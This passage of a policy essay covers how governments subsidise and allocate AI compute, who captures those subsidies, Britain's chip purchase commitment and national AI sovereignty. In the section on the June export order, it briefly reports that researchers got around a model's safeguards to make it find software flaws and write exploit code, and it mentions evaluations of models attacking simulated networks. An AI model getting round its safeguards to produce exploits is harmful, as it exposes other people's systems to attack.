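That took around 60 experts, and applicants had to submit test runs and detailed plans. Allen and Taufer point out that this work is hardest for researchers who teach a lot and have no office to help with proposals, and that nobody reimburses applicants for the effort they put into failed proposals. Some of rich universities' advantage may come from their skill at applying.

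| Way of choosing | Failure it avoids | Failure it risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review | Hours for weak projects and inflated requests | Delay, paperwork and a bias towards known names and safe ideas |
| First come, first served | Delay | Hours for whoever hears first, with little check on quality |
| Lottery among sound proposals | Favouritism and false precision between near-equals | A better project may lose to a slightly worse one |
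| Small co-payment | Requests for hours the applicant barely values | Shutting out people with no budget |
| Auction | Hours for users who value them less than others do | Hours for whoever has the most money |

The method for choosing recipients should depend on the size of the award. ACCESS, which replaced XSEDE in 2022, approves small requests quickly and sends large ones to competitive review. Speed matters more for small awards because a mistake wastes little computing time. A lottery suits the middle of the ranking, where reviewers can't reliably tell the ninth-best proposal from the twelfth.

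Even a low co-payment can discourage waste. At the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 for an H100 hour, a 10% charge would be about 24 cents, enough to deter an applicant who values an hour at 20 cents. At that rate, a start-up making the average request to Britain's Sovereign AI fund, about 335,000 hours, would pay roughly $79,000. A company with investors could afford that, but most of the academics Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed could not.

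A programme could instead give each academic an equal budget of points to bid for computing time. Such an auction would not favour rich universities and would encourage people to move less urgent jobs away from busy weeks. One researcher in the same survey said that waits on a university cluster got much longer around deadlines.

The United States has to settle such questions soon, because the current award for ACCESS ends in 2027 and the centre that will run the permanent National AI Research Resource is still deciding how the resource will work. The NSF gave $35 million for the centre in September 2026, after a pilot that supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

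### Machines, vouchers, model credits or engineers

Owning machines is much cheaper than renting them if they stay busy. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues put the price of a server with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip, at under $200,000. Reserving the same server from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Over five years, owning works out to 57 cents per GPU-hour, excluding electricity and staff, compared with $1.86 for renting. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) had already called for a government-funded academic cloud, partly because buying the hardware for one project would have cost about half as much as renting it.

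A public cluster avoids the cloud company's margin, but it can sit idle or have the wrong chips. A voucher avoids both problems, because the holder chooses the machine and the state pays only for hours used. At the same $1.86, vouchers would cost less than a public server only if the server sat idle about 70% of the time. They make more sense for short projects and unusual chips, or while a government is still building its cluster.

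Many scientists need to use a good model rather than train one. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that by 2024 the average new foundation model was 6.9 times larger than the average one scientists used, and that scientists in every field tended to use models at least three years old. Papers that used larger models attracted more citations, but this is another correlation, and well-funded groups may be more likely to have both. Some research, such as counting cells in photographs, may not need a larger model.

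Credits for using existing models would avoid paying for training that someone else has already done. But a company can change or withdraw its model, and then nobody can repeat the experiments that used it. In the same study, 78% of the models that scientists adopted were open, meaning anyone can download and modify them. A programme could reduce the problem by running open models on a public cluster and giving credits for company models only where the open ones fall short.

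Where machines already exist, hiring engineers may be the best value for money. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training a small language model on four A100s would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days with the best combination of standard software techniques. That saves more time than doubling the number of chips would. If engineers saved 10% of the computing time on Isambard-AI, they would free the equivalent of 545 chips, which cost about £13.6 million. The same sum would pay 27 engineers £100,000 a year for the machine's five-year life. Hiring them would also meet the need that researchers put first in the 2022 survey, although public centres have to compete with AI companies for the same people.

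### Start-ups

Governments help start-ups because they want more competition for the largest technology companies and want AI businesses to grow at home. Spillovers are a weaker justification for helping start-ups than for helping researchers, because a start-up has good reason to keep its discoveries private.

Free computing time can do little for competition at the frontier. Britain's Sovereign AI fund has offered each start-up up to 1 million GPU-hours, worth about $2.4 million at the March price. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing bill for one quarter at around 4,000 times that amount. A start-up with that help might still compete in a narrower field, such as drug discovery or models for a language that large companies neglect.

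Critics say officials are bad at predicting which projects will succeed. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* lists four criteria for computing time: strategic relevance to British capability, a route to growth, technical quality and ambition, and a substantial need for compute. Investors also judge growth and technical quality, and they lose their own money when they are wrong. Officials have a better claim to judge strategic relevance, but that criterion is vague enough to justify almost any choice.

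The four criteria don't cover whether the project would go ahead without help. If investors would have paid anyway, publicly funded computing time mostly makes the founders and investors richer. One estimate in the UK government's review is that firms with grants from Innovate UK, the national innovation agency, earned a return of 73%. Private investors look for returns that high, so the estimate supports the subsidy only if something kept them away, such as the difficulty of judging an untested technology.

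In a 2017 paper, the economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy start-ups that narrowly won a government research grant with those that narrowly missed one. She found that a small early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, while larger follow-on grants had little effect. If the same is true of AI, governments should give modest amounts of computing time to many new companies and leave larger funding to investors.

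A foreign company may also buy a successful start-up. Google bought the London AI company DeepMind in 2014, and the Japanese group SoftBank bought Graphcore, a British designer of AI chips, in 2024. Britain still benefits from DeepMind, which kept its headquarters and much of its research in London, but control of the company and its future profits went abroad. A government that takes shares in return for computing time at least gets part of the sale price.

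The government can also help start-ups by buying their products. Sovereign AI has up to £180 million for contracts with British start-ups and smaller companies, to meet needs such as raising productivity in the health service. The companies keep their intellectual property. If one of them later moves abroad, the government will still have received something for its money.

### Capture by suppliers, and "public AI"

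The largest gains from a research programme may go to the companies that sell it chips and cloud services. Davies and Vipra, who interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts for the Ada Lovelace Institute, call this value capture. They warn that it can happen with public AI clusters as well as vouchers, because a cluster can also entrench a monopoly if the government does nothing else to shape the market. On a cluster of Nvidia chips, for example, another generation of researchers learns to write code for Nvidia's software.

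They recommend protecting compute strategy from industry lobbying, using purchases to support a wider industrial policy, and considering conditions on users. They also want governments to provide data and skills along with the machines, so that a wider range of organisations can benefit. Most of this is sensible, though lobbyists are hard to shut out when suppliers know more about the technology than buyers do.

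Supporters of "public AI" want to go further, but define it differently. The Mozilla Foundation stresses open resources and uses that the market neglects. The Public AI network adds accountability to the public, and the British think tank Common Wealth argues for public ownership. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026), a policy brief for the Bertelsmann Stiftung in Germany, calls for universal access, public goals and public control. It warns that without these requirements, the EU's plan to spend more than €1 billion on bringing AI into industry may mainly subsidise private firms. It also proposes that the EU fund a family of open-source models, along with the data and software to make them useful.

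Openness fits the spillover argument because results that anyone can use spread further. But a policy of universal access doesn't determine who goes first when there are too few chips, and open licences may deter companies that want to protect their intellectual property.

Governments can handle that conflict by giving free computing time to companies that publish their results, as the American Energy Department does, and charging the full cost to those that keep them private. Governments have long attached conditions to public money for computers. In the 1950s and 1960s, according to Aldighieri and Malpassi, the NSF would help a university pay for a computer only if the whole campus could use it.

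## When chips are scarce, who ends up with the subsidy?

The people who receive a subsidy don't always keep it. Farm subsidies raise the price of farmland, and college tuition tends to rise with federal student aid, as Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) points out. Landowners and colleges therefore collect part of the money. Economists call the final division of the gains the incidence of a subsidy. The worry is that public money for computing time pushes up rental prices and ends up with cloud companies and chip makers.

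Who benefits from the subsidy depends on which side of the market adjusts more easily. When higher rents quickly bring more machines into use, sellers compete for the new business and users keep most of the subsidy. When the number of machines hardly changes, buyers with extra money bid for the same hours, and rents rise until some of them stop bidding.

### The arithmetic

The supply elasticity, S, is the percentage by which sellers increase the hours they offer when the rent rises by 1%. The demand elasticity, D, is the percentage by which buyers cut the hours they buy when their cost rises by 1%.

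Suppose the state pays $1 towards every hour, and this raises the rent by x dollars. Sellers receive x more per hour, so the hours they offer grow in proportion to S × x. Buyers pay x more in rent but get the $1, so an hour costs them 1 − x less, and the hours they want grow in proportion to D × (1 − x). The market balances when the two increases are equal, so S × x = D × (1 − x). Sellers therefore keep a share x = D/(S + D) of a small subsidy.

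If S = 0.1 and D = 0.5, a 10% rise in rents would increase the hours supplied by only 1%, while buyers would cut their use by 5%. Sellers would keep 0.5/0.6 of the subsidy, or 83 cents of each dollar, and buyers would keep 17 cents. These values of S and D are plausible for a market short of chips, but they are not measurements.

Most compute programmes help only a few users. If the state pays the dollar subsidy on only 2 of every 100 hours, the rent rises by 2% of 83 cents, or about 1.7 cents.

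| Per 100 hours (illustrative) | All buyers get $1 an hour | Buyers of 2 hours get $1 an hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State pays | $100.00 | $2.00 |
| Subsidised users gain | $16.67 | $1.97 |
| Sellers gain | $83.33 | $1.67 |
| Other buyers lose | Nothing | $1.63 |

The favoured users keep almost the whole dollar, so the programme will look like a success to anyone who interviews them. Sellers still gain $1.67 for every $2.00 the state spends, but nearly all of that gain now comes from the other buyers, who each pay a rent increase too small to trace.

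Chip hours shift in much the same way. If the rent started at $10 and the whole market were a million hours, the favoured users would take about 983 more hours. Other buyers would give up 817 of those, about five-sixths, and only the rest would come from new supply. Targeted help does get its recipients more chip time, but mostly by taking it from other buyers.

The same fraction applies when a government buys machines outright. The $9 billion that the White House wants for its spy agencies might buy 72,000 to 86,000 chips. At these elasticities, about 60,000 to 72,000 of them would otherwise have gone to other customers.

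Displacement is smaller if the recipients would have rented the GPU-hours anyway. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, cites Scott Wallsten's finding that American firms used small-business research grants in place of other money, with little or no increase in their research spending. A start-up that wins free GPU-hours may likewise cancel its cloud contract, which puts those hours back on the market, so other users lose no computing time but no extra research gets done.

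Small users probably give up most of the displaced hours. AI companies with five-year contracts have fixed rents, so a rent increase falls first on customers who rent by the month. Many of these customers are start-ups and university groups like the ones the programme is meant to help.

A single programme has almost no effect on world rents. Isambard-AI, for example, has less than 0.04% of the world's AI computing power. But if all governments' purchases together added 5% to demand, rents would rise by about 8% at the same elasticities.

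### Research grants and physicists' pay

The closest precedent economists have tested is the effect of American research spending on scientists' pay. Most research money goes on salaries, and training a physicist takes years, so the supply of scientists can't grow quickly when funding rises. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used census survey data to show that federal research spending raised scientists' wages significantly, which means some of the money bought no extra research.

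The data cover 1968 to 1994, when much federal research money went to defence. According to Forbes ASAP, pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not for mining, civil, industrial or chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence. A general rise in engineers' pay is therefore less likely to explain the result. Romer reports that federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy between 1980 and 1984, which by Goolsbee's estimates raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%.

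Forbes ASAP reported that most of the money went into higher salaries. Goolsbee was more cautious, writing that conventional estimates of the policy's effect are perhaps 30% to 50% too high. If so, between a quarter and a third of the apparent increase in research was really higher pay. Goolsbee also found that federal spending displaced other research. A computer manufacturer with no federal contracts had to pay its electrical engineers more because the government was bidding for them, and could therefore afford less research.

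Later work is more favorable to subsidies. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen) compared industries across rich countries and firms within France, and found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. The abstract, which The National Interest's *Note to Trump* quotes, attributes this to real increases in research jobs and "not just higher labor costs". *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (Thomson and Jensen, 2013) looked at 25 countries and found that research employment responded to tax subsidies at least as strongly as earlier studies had found for research spending. If the money had gone mainly into pay, employment would have responded less. *The impact of R&D policies* (Fornaro, 2026), a review of about 20 years of studies, also concludes that public support tends to draw in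 private research money.

These results can fit with Goolsbee's. Wages can jump in the first years of a spending boom and employment can catch up later, as people change fields, move countries or finish their training. Subsidies for computing time could likewise raise rents first and bring more machines later.

The analogy fails in three ways, though. Governments paid for a large share of American research but buy only a small part of the world's computing time, so each programme moves prices less. Higher pay for researchers mostly went to Americans, who paid tax on it and spent it at home, whereas most of the gain goes to foreign companies when Britain or India bids up the price of renting chips. Physicists also become more useful with experience, while chips become obsolete.

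Romer considered the argument that research subsidies could at least buy more equipment, such as computers, if manufacturers could readily supply it, but replied that subsidising the equipment directly would be cheaper. A government that followed that advice in 2026 would have been subsidising one of the scarcest things a researcher needs.

### When more money brings more computing

Factories can respond more to higher prices over several years. The supply elasticity might then be 2 instead of 0.1, and sellers would keep 20 cents of each subsidy dollar paid to all buyers instead of 83. But fast growth alone doesn't make supply elastic. The computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, yet a new subsidy adds little to it if the wafer and memory plants are already at full capacity. Chip makers also build new plants only for demand that they expect to last. A five-year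 commitment to buy therefore increases supply more than a one-off grant of the same size, although few governments buy enough to affect TSMC's plans.

A subsidy has a different effect when machines are idle. About four-fifths of the GPUs in India's public programme stood unused in early 2026. A subsidy that put them to work would have displaced nobody, and their owners had no reason to raise the rent. The same applies to half-empty Chinese data centres and to the servers that went unsold in November, if they suit the users. Governments tend to act during a shortage, when their money moves prices most. A voucher scheme that became more generous as more machines fell idle would get more computing for the same money, though fewer people would be asking for help by then.

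Some sellers ration instead of raising rents, as cloud companies did in early 2026 when they picked the customers they preferred. At a fixed rent, sellers can't capture a subsidy through the price, but a voucher holder may not get any computing time. If the holder does get a machine and the stock is fixed, another customer loses as many hours as the holder gains, so displacement is complete instead of five-sixths. Sellers can still profit in other ways, such as asking for larger deposits or longer contracts.

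Public money does more when it goes to whatever is limiting supply. Romer argued this about scientists and proposed paying universities to train more of them. Dugoua (2025) similarly argues in *How Does Government Funding Fuel Scientists* that education may be the most direct way to get more innovation. For computing, the equivalent is to fund power, cooling, factories and better chip designs. If finished chips are waiting for data centres, a new grid connection puts them to work and adds to the world's supply. If chips are scarce, the same connection mostly attracts machines that would have run in another country, which may suit the host but doesn't increase the world's computing.

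### Britain's order for unproven chips

Britain is trying to add a source of supply. In November 2025, the AI minister announced an advance purchase commitment, under which the government would act as "first customer" for promising British chip companies (Narayan, 2025, *New Measures Harnessing AI to Deliver National Renewal and Boost Jobs, Growth*). It would spend up to £100 million, subject to due diligence, on the companies' AI chips for public supercomputers once the chips had reached a performance benchmark.

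Governments had used the idea for vaccines. In 2009, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to top up the price of pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Participating manufacturers had to commit to supplying doses for years, which gave them a reason to build factories. Those vaccines were already close to market, so the scheme is better evidence that a promised sale can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. Britain modelled its chip scheme on its Covid vaccine purchases, according to *UK government will buy tech to boost AI sector*. In the same article, Liz Kendall, then the science secretary, conceded that £100 million "sounds small compared to the billions being spent" in America and China.

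DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) raised the sum to £150 million in June. The ministry reasons that large customers won't buy a chip until it has been proven in a working system, and that a young company struggles to find a first buyer. This is a better argument than a general wish for British chips, because the first buyer takes a risk and later buyers learn from the result without paying for it.

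The government had planned to make the award in the summer but made it in December. Three companies, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, won contracts worth £146.8 million, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *British AI hardware pioneers backed with over £140 million in further support* (2026). All three are British, although the June plan did not say that the chips had to come from companies based in Britain, according to Raconteur's *UK AI growth funding*. The contracts are worth about $200 million, which is roughly what Nvidia sold to data centres every four hours in the quarter to late October.

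Fractile wants to stack memory directly on top of the processor, because AI chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Lumai, which began at the University of Oxford, performs calculations with light. Such designs will get more computing out of the scarce parts of the supply chain if they do more work per wafer and per watt. Otherwise, they will compete with Nvidia for the same factories.

The benchmark is the main protection for taxpayers. If the contracts keep the original terms, a company whose chip misses the benchmark gets nothing. But officials have to choose a test that resembles real work, since a chip can be very fast on one popular model and of little use for anything else. They also have to guess how good rival chips will be. A standard that looked demanding in 2026 could be ordinary by the time the chips arrive, and the state would still have to buy them. The contracts could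 instead compare each chip with the best rival on sale at delivery, though a start-up would find it harder to borrow against such a promise.

A failure would still hurt researchers. Fractile had no production chip in November and plans its first shipments for 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026). The new chips are due to go into Britain's planned AI supercomputer in early 2028, but in the summer DSIT was still looking for a site. The supercomputer will open with less computing capacity than planned if the chips fail, and even working chips will lose value in storage if the building is late.

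The order may also have come too late to make much difference to Fractile. A month earlier the company had raised more than £500 million from investors, at a valuation above £5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Even if Fractile got all £146.8 million, that would be less than a third of what it had just raised. Investors may have been more willing to put money in because they expected a government order, which officials had been promising for a year, but nobody outside the deal can tell how much that mattered.

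The state also has a conflict of interest. Its Sovereign AI fund invested in OLIX in the summer and in Fractile in November, so interpreting the benchmark results generously would protect the value of the government's own shares. An independent laboratory could run the tests. The June plan already pays for one that evaluates new AI hardware, although the fund works with that laboratory too.

Despite these weaknesses, the commitment has a better chance of adding capacity than an ordinary purchase. DSIT also planned a tender worth up to £250 million, including tax, for a company to manage computing time rented from several cloud providers. That will help British researchers sooner and with much less risk, but it adds another bidder for existing machines.

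### Ageing chips

A computer that a government buys today will lose value each year as better, cheaper ones come out. Suppose each year's new chips do 40% more work for the same money. A chip's output is then worth about 29% less each year, because customers can get the same work done more cheaply on a newer one. Over a five-year life, the first year provides 35% of the chip's total value and the first two years 60%. If a machine that cost £225 million, the price of Isambard-AI, sat unused for its first year, the loss would be about £79 million, compared with £45 million if the cost were spread evenly over five years.

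Slow programmes therefore waste more than they seem to, because a year spent writing the rules for access uses up the machine's most valuable year. Renting shifts some of the risk of falling value to the cloud company, which charges for taking it, but a five-year lease at a fixed rent leaves most of that risk with the state.

When chips are scarce, old ones can hold their value for longer than expected. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI technology was changing so fast. But that winter, rents on the three-year-old H100 rose by almost 40%, and public bodies that already owned H100s benefited. Budgeting for a repeat would be unwise, since a surplus would push the value of old machines down faster than usual.

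### The cost of raising taxes

A dollar of public spending costs the public more than a dollar, because taxes discourage some work and investment. 1992 guidance from the American budget office put the extra cost at about 25 cents, though estimates vary a good deal with the tax. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, include a price for public funds in a model of how governments could divide their money between data, compute, AI models and local norms. They don't estimate that price, but they give a sensible rule that a government should stop adding to compute when the last dollar would do more good in one of the other three.

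At an extra 25 cents per dollar, the $2.00 subsidy in the earlier example costs $2.50. The gains to favoured users and sellers, less the losses of other buyers, come to $2.00, which is 50 cents short of the cost. At a rent of $10 an hour, the favoured users gained about a tenth of an hour for every 100 hours in the market. To make up the 50 cents, this extra computing would have to bring the rest of society benefits worth about $5 an hour, half the rent. This assumes the displaced users' work had no wider benefits. Open research would meet this requirement more easily than a start-up's private work.

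A government that counts only the effects on its own citizens gets nearly the same answer. Britain could ignore the sellers' $1.67 and the other buyers' $1.63, since most of both falls abroad. The shortfall would then be 53 cents instead of 50.

### The case for waiting

If chips improve by 40% a year, a ministry that waits a year gets 40% more computing for its budget. Waiting makes sense unless the delay would cut the value of the work by more than 29%. Few research projects would lose that much, but a spy agency's work in a crisis might, and so might the work of a company whose rivals are about to launch the same product.

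But the same calculation would favour waiting every year, so the ministry would never buy anything. It also leaves out what people learn by using a machine. Staff who have run one AI cluster will run the next one better, and students trained on old chips can move to new ones. Rents may also not fall when expected, as H100 users found in early 2026.

High rental prices strengthen the case for delaying purchases, because the state pays more for each hour and, with few spare machines available, takes more of those hours from other users. A government that waits for a surplus gets more computing for its money and takes less of it from others. A legislature could put money into a multi-year fund and let officials spend it faster when rental prices fall below a set level. This would be politically difficult because ministers would have to leave money unspent during a shortage, while researchers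 queued, and spend it when newspapers were reporting a glut.

Buying in stages is easier to defend. A government that spends a fifth of its budget each year always has some current chips and never spends the whole budget when prices peak. It gives up some bulk discounts, and its engineers have to keep several generations of machines working together. Britain's new supercomputer partly follows this pattern. Most of its money for specialised chips is meant for the second phase, by which time officials will know whether the first ones work.

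## Does owning data centres protect a country from being cut off?

A government can lose an AI service it already pays for within hours. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its newest model in two versions: Fable 5 for the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that day, said the company would have to switch both versions off for everyone. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models stayed available.

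### The June order

The department acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to make the model find several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could do the same. As Tech Policy Press pointed out, the department did not publish its letter, so outsiders know its reasons mostly second-hand.

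On 26 June the department let a group of American organisations that run critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both versions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. When the controls ended, the company was still working with officials on giving foreign network defenders access to Mythos 5.

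The legal basis was new. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown, says the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some members thought it had none. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority. If a court agreed, Congress could still grant that authority by passing the bill.

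Allied governments had no warning. At a G7 summit on 17 June, French President Emmanuel Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2026). He also argued that nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The leaders discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the most advanced models. Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reported that Macron also raised the matter with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

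The damage was limited because the models were only three days old and customers could go back to older ones. A longer order covering every American model would be far more serious, and switching to another American company might not help. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same month OpenAI limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the government's request.

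### What a foreign government can withdraw

A domestic data centre gives more protection against some kinds of cut-off than others.

| What is withdrawn | Effect on users | Does a domestic data centre help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A model on the developer's servers | The service stops at once | Only if it can run a different model |
| A cloud service | Programs and data become unreachable at once | Yes, if a domestic operator runs it and holds copies of the data |
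| New chips | Existing machines work but fall behind | Yes, for a few years |
| Spare parts | Capacity shrinks as machines fail | Yes, while its stock of spares lasts |
| Software updates | Old software runs, with known security flaws | Partly, if the machines can work offline |

The June order required Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, so customers who used it through other companies' clouds lost it at the same time. *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), by the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body, concluded that having the computers on French soil might help France in negotiations but would not prevent an American service from being switched off. A state with its own copy of the model's weights on an isolated network would be much safer, but developers of closed models keep them on servers they control and rarely give foreign governments a copy.

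With cloud services, as with demands for data, the operator's nationality matters more than the data centre's location. The council cites Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, who lost access to American digital services after the United States sanctioned him in 2025. An American company running a data centre in Paris would have to obey the same sanctions. A French operator could keep the machines running, although it might have to give up its American business to do so.

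A ban on new chips works slowly. If the computing power a dollar buys grows by 40% a year, a country that could import no chips for three years would keep all the computing it started with, but its rivals could buy 2.7 times as much per dollar as when the ban began. The country would have time to negotiate or find another supplier. Hospitals using AI to transcribe doctors' notes might hardly notice the ban, while a company training models to compete with OpenAI's would soon fall behind.

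A cluster cut off from spare parts would also lose its chips gradually. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty GPUs and GPU memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its chips a year. Many faults are repairable, so the true loss was probably lower. Even at 9% a year, a cluster without replacements would still have three-quarters of its chips after three years.

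The chips' driver software keeps working without updates, but newly discovered security flaws stay unfixed and the newest models may not run on it. Some buyers also fear that a manufacturer could disable chips remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips have no kill switch. Some members of the US Congress want exported chips to report their location. This would not switch the chips off, but it would make foreign buyers more suspicious.

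### What would run on the machines?

If the United States withdrew the leading American models, a government with its own data centre would need another model to run there. It could use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. CEPA, a Washington think tank on European affairs, says one attraction of open models is that no country can suddenly ban their use. This is true of a copy that a government already has, but it may not be true of the next version.

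Some open models are now good enough to be a serious fallback. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the British and American governments' AI testing institutes tested Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. The institutes had it attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten tries. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest finished six or seven times in ten.

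The gap was wider on a harder test, in which models had to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so on about 20. The institutes had turned off the closed models' safeguards to measure what they could do, so ordinary customers would have got less from them. A country that defended its networks with Kimi K3 could still face attackers with better tools. The difference would matter much less for translating documents or summarising case files.

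Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, the weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s. They would fit in one Nvidia cabinet of 72 Grace Blackwell chips, which would cost $7.5 million to $9 million, including its share of the building, at the prices Jensen Huang gave in 2025. A service for a whole government would need many cabinets. Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, estimate that domestic machines for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Training frontier models costs billions, and the cost rises every year.

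This fallback depends partly on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. Beijing could stop them, for example if someone used a model to attack Chinese interests. It would need to add little to its existing rules, according to Compliance Week, a trade publication for corporate compliance staff. Companies may also choose to stop. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has withheld the weights of some of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max.

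American policy could also limit a country's access to open models. In July there were reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese ones. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others replied with a public statement that network defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell closed models, were pressing officials in the opposite direction that week. If the United States restricted Chinese models and pressed its allies to follow, a country could lose access to both American closed models and new Chinese open ones because of decisions in Washington.

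Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of models they have obtained lawfully, along with machines that can run them. The copies cost almost nothing to store. They become outdated, though perhaps not by much if someone keeps releasing new open models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the most advanced AI from spreading. If they are right, the main effect on a country that loses access will be a delay in getting the most advanced AI.

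A downloaded model has risks of its own. Users can remove its safeguards, and a government may not know what the developer trained it on. Running it on an isolated network stops it from sending data abroad, but detecting subtly bad answers on politically sensitive subjects takes skilled testers, and few countries have enough.

### How independent are national projects?

In April 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS began counting government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires the government to provide documented support, treat domestic AI as a strategic asset, and invest in actual infrastructure, models or data. Where the budget is public, the government must contribute at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The computers must be in the country or its region. An organisation counts as a partner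 if the project critically depends on its technology, even without a formal partnership.

In April, 31% of the projects disclosed no foreign partner. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which uses data to June, puts the figure at 37%. Four-fifths of the projects with a foreign partner involve an American company, so about half of all projects do. Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects. The index now includes 184 projects in 67 countries, although the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the disclosed investment. (The investment totals mix announced plans with money already spent.)

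The rise from 31% to 37% may be weak evidence of independence. The index's entry for a planned $97 million computing centre for health research in Galicia, Spain, names only Spanish and EU partners and no type of chip. When the centre orders chips, it will very probably buy them from an American company. Entries for newly announced projects often have such gaps, so some of the increase may disappear as the projects choose suppliers. The entry for A.X K1, a model that a group led by SK Telecom built in South Korea, lists only Korean partners, although the group trained it on Nvidia chips.

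CNAS argues that a country that builds its own data centres to escape American cloud companies only shifts its dependence from one part of the American supply chain to another. This is true, but the shift can be worth paying for, because losing access to new chips does harm much more slowly than losing a cloud service. Abu Dhabi's "sovereign AI cloud", a $3.54 billion project with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, runs on Oracle's cloud, so an American order to Oracle could stop it in a day. SK Telecom bought its own chips and its group published its model's weights, so a ban on chip exports to South Korea would leave it with a working model and the machines to run it.

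More governments now pay for models trained from scratch. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), about 40% of governments' model projects take this approach, partly because governments fear losing access to foreign models. All of the resulting models are far behind the frontier, and about two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, a fortieth as many as Kimi K3. Most other projects adapt a foreign open-weight model, usually an American one. But projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE now build on Alibaba's Qwen, which was largely absent from such work before 2025.

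### What the Gulf states gave for chips

A country may have to accept conditions set by the US government to buy American chips in large numbers. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Saudi Arabia's state-owned HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not list them. The Middle East Institute (2026) urged the department to publish the requirements so that other countries would know what to expect.

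Some of the UAE's concessions to the United States are public. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. In May 2025 it also promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it builds at home. G42 had already agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024.

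According to *The Gulf sovereignty paradox*, the UAE is planning a five-gigawatt data centre campus that could become the largest AI site outside the United States. G42 is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and others, and the first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. The 35,000 chips that the Commerce Department approved for G42 in November would need only about 73 megawatts, at the industry's usual 480 chips per megawatt, or about 1.5% of the planned campus. American officials have to approve the rest too, and they can ask for something each time. The host has a strong reason to agree while the campus is half finished, because it has already paid for land, buildings and power.

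Yew and colleagues compare such arrangements with the concessions that Middle Eastern governments gave American and British oil companies in the twentieth century. The host had the territory, while the foreign company had the technology and much of the control. The comparison is useful, but the Gulf states would find an AI campus much harder to nationalise. A state that seized an oil field could go on pumping and selling oil for decades, but the machines in a seized American-run data centre would lose much of their value in a few years, and the state would have no licence to replace them.

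Once American companies have spent billions in the Gulf, a cut-off would hurt them too, and they would lobby against it. That gives the Gulf real protection, although Anthropic's customers and revenue did not save the company from the June order.

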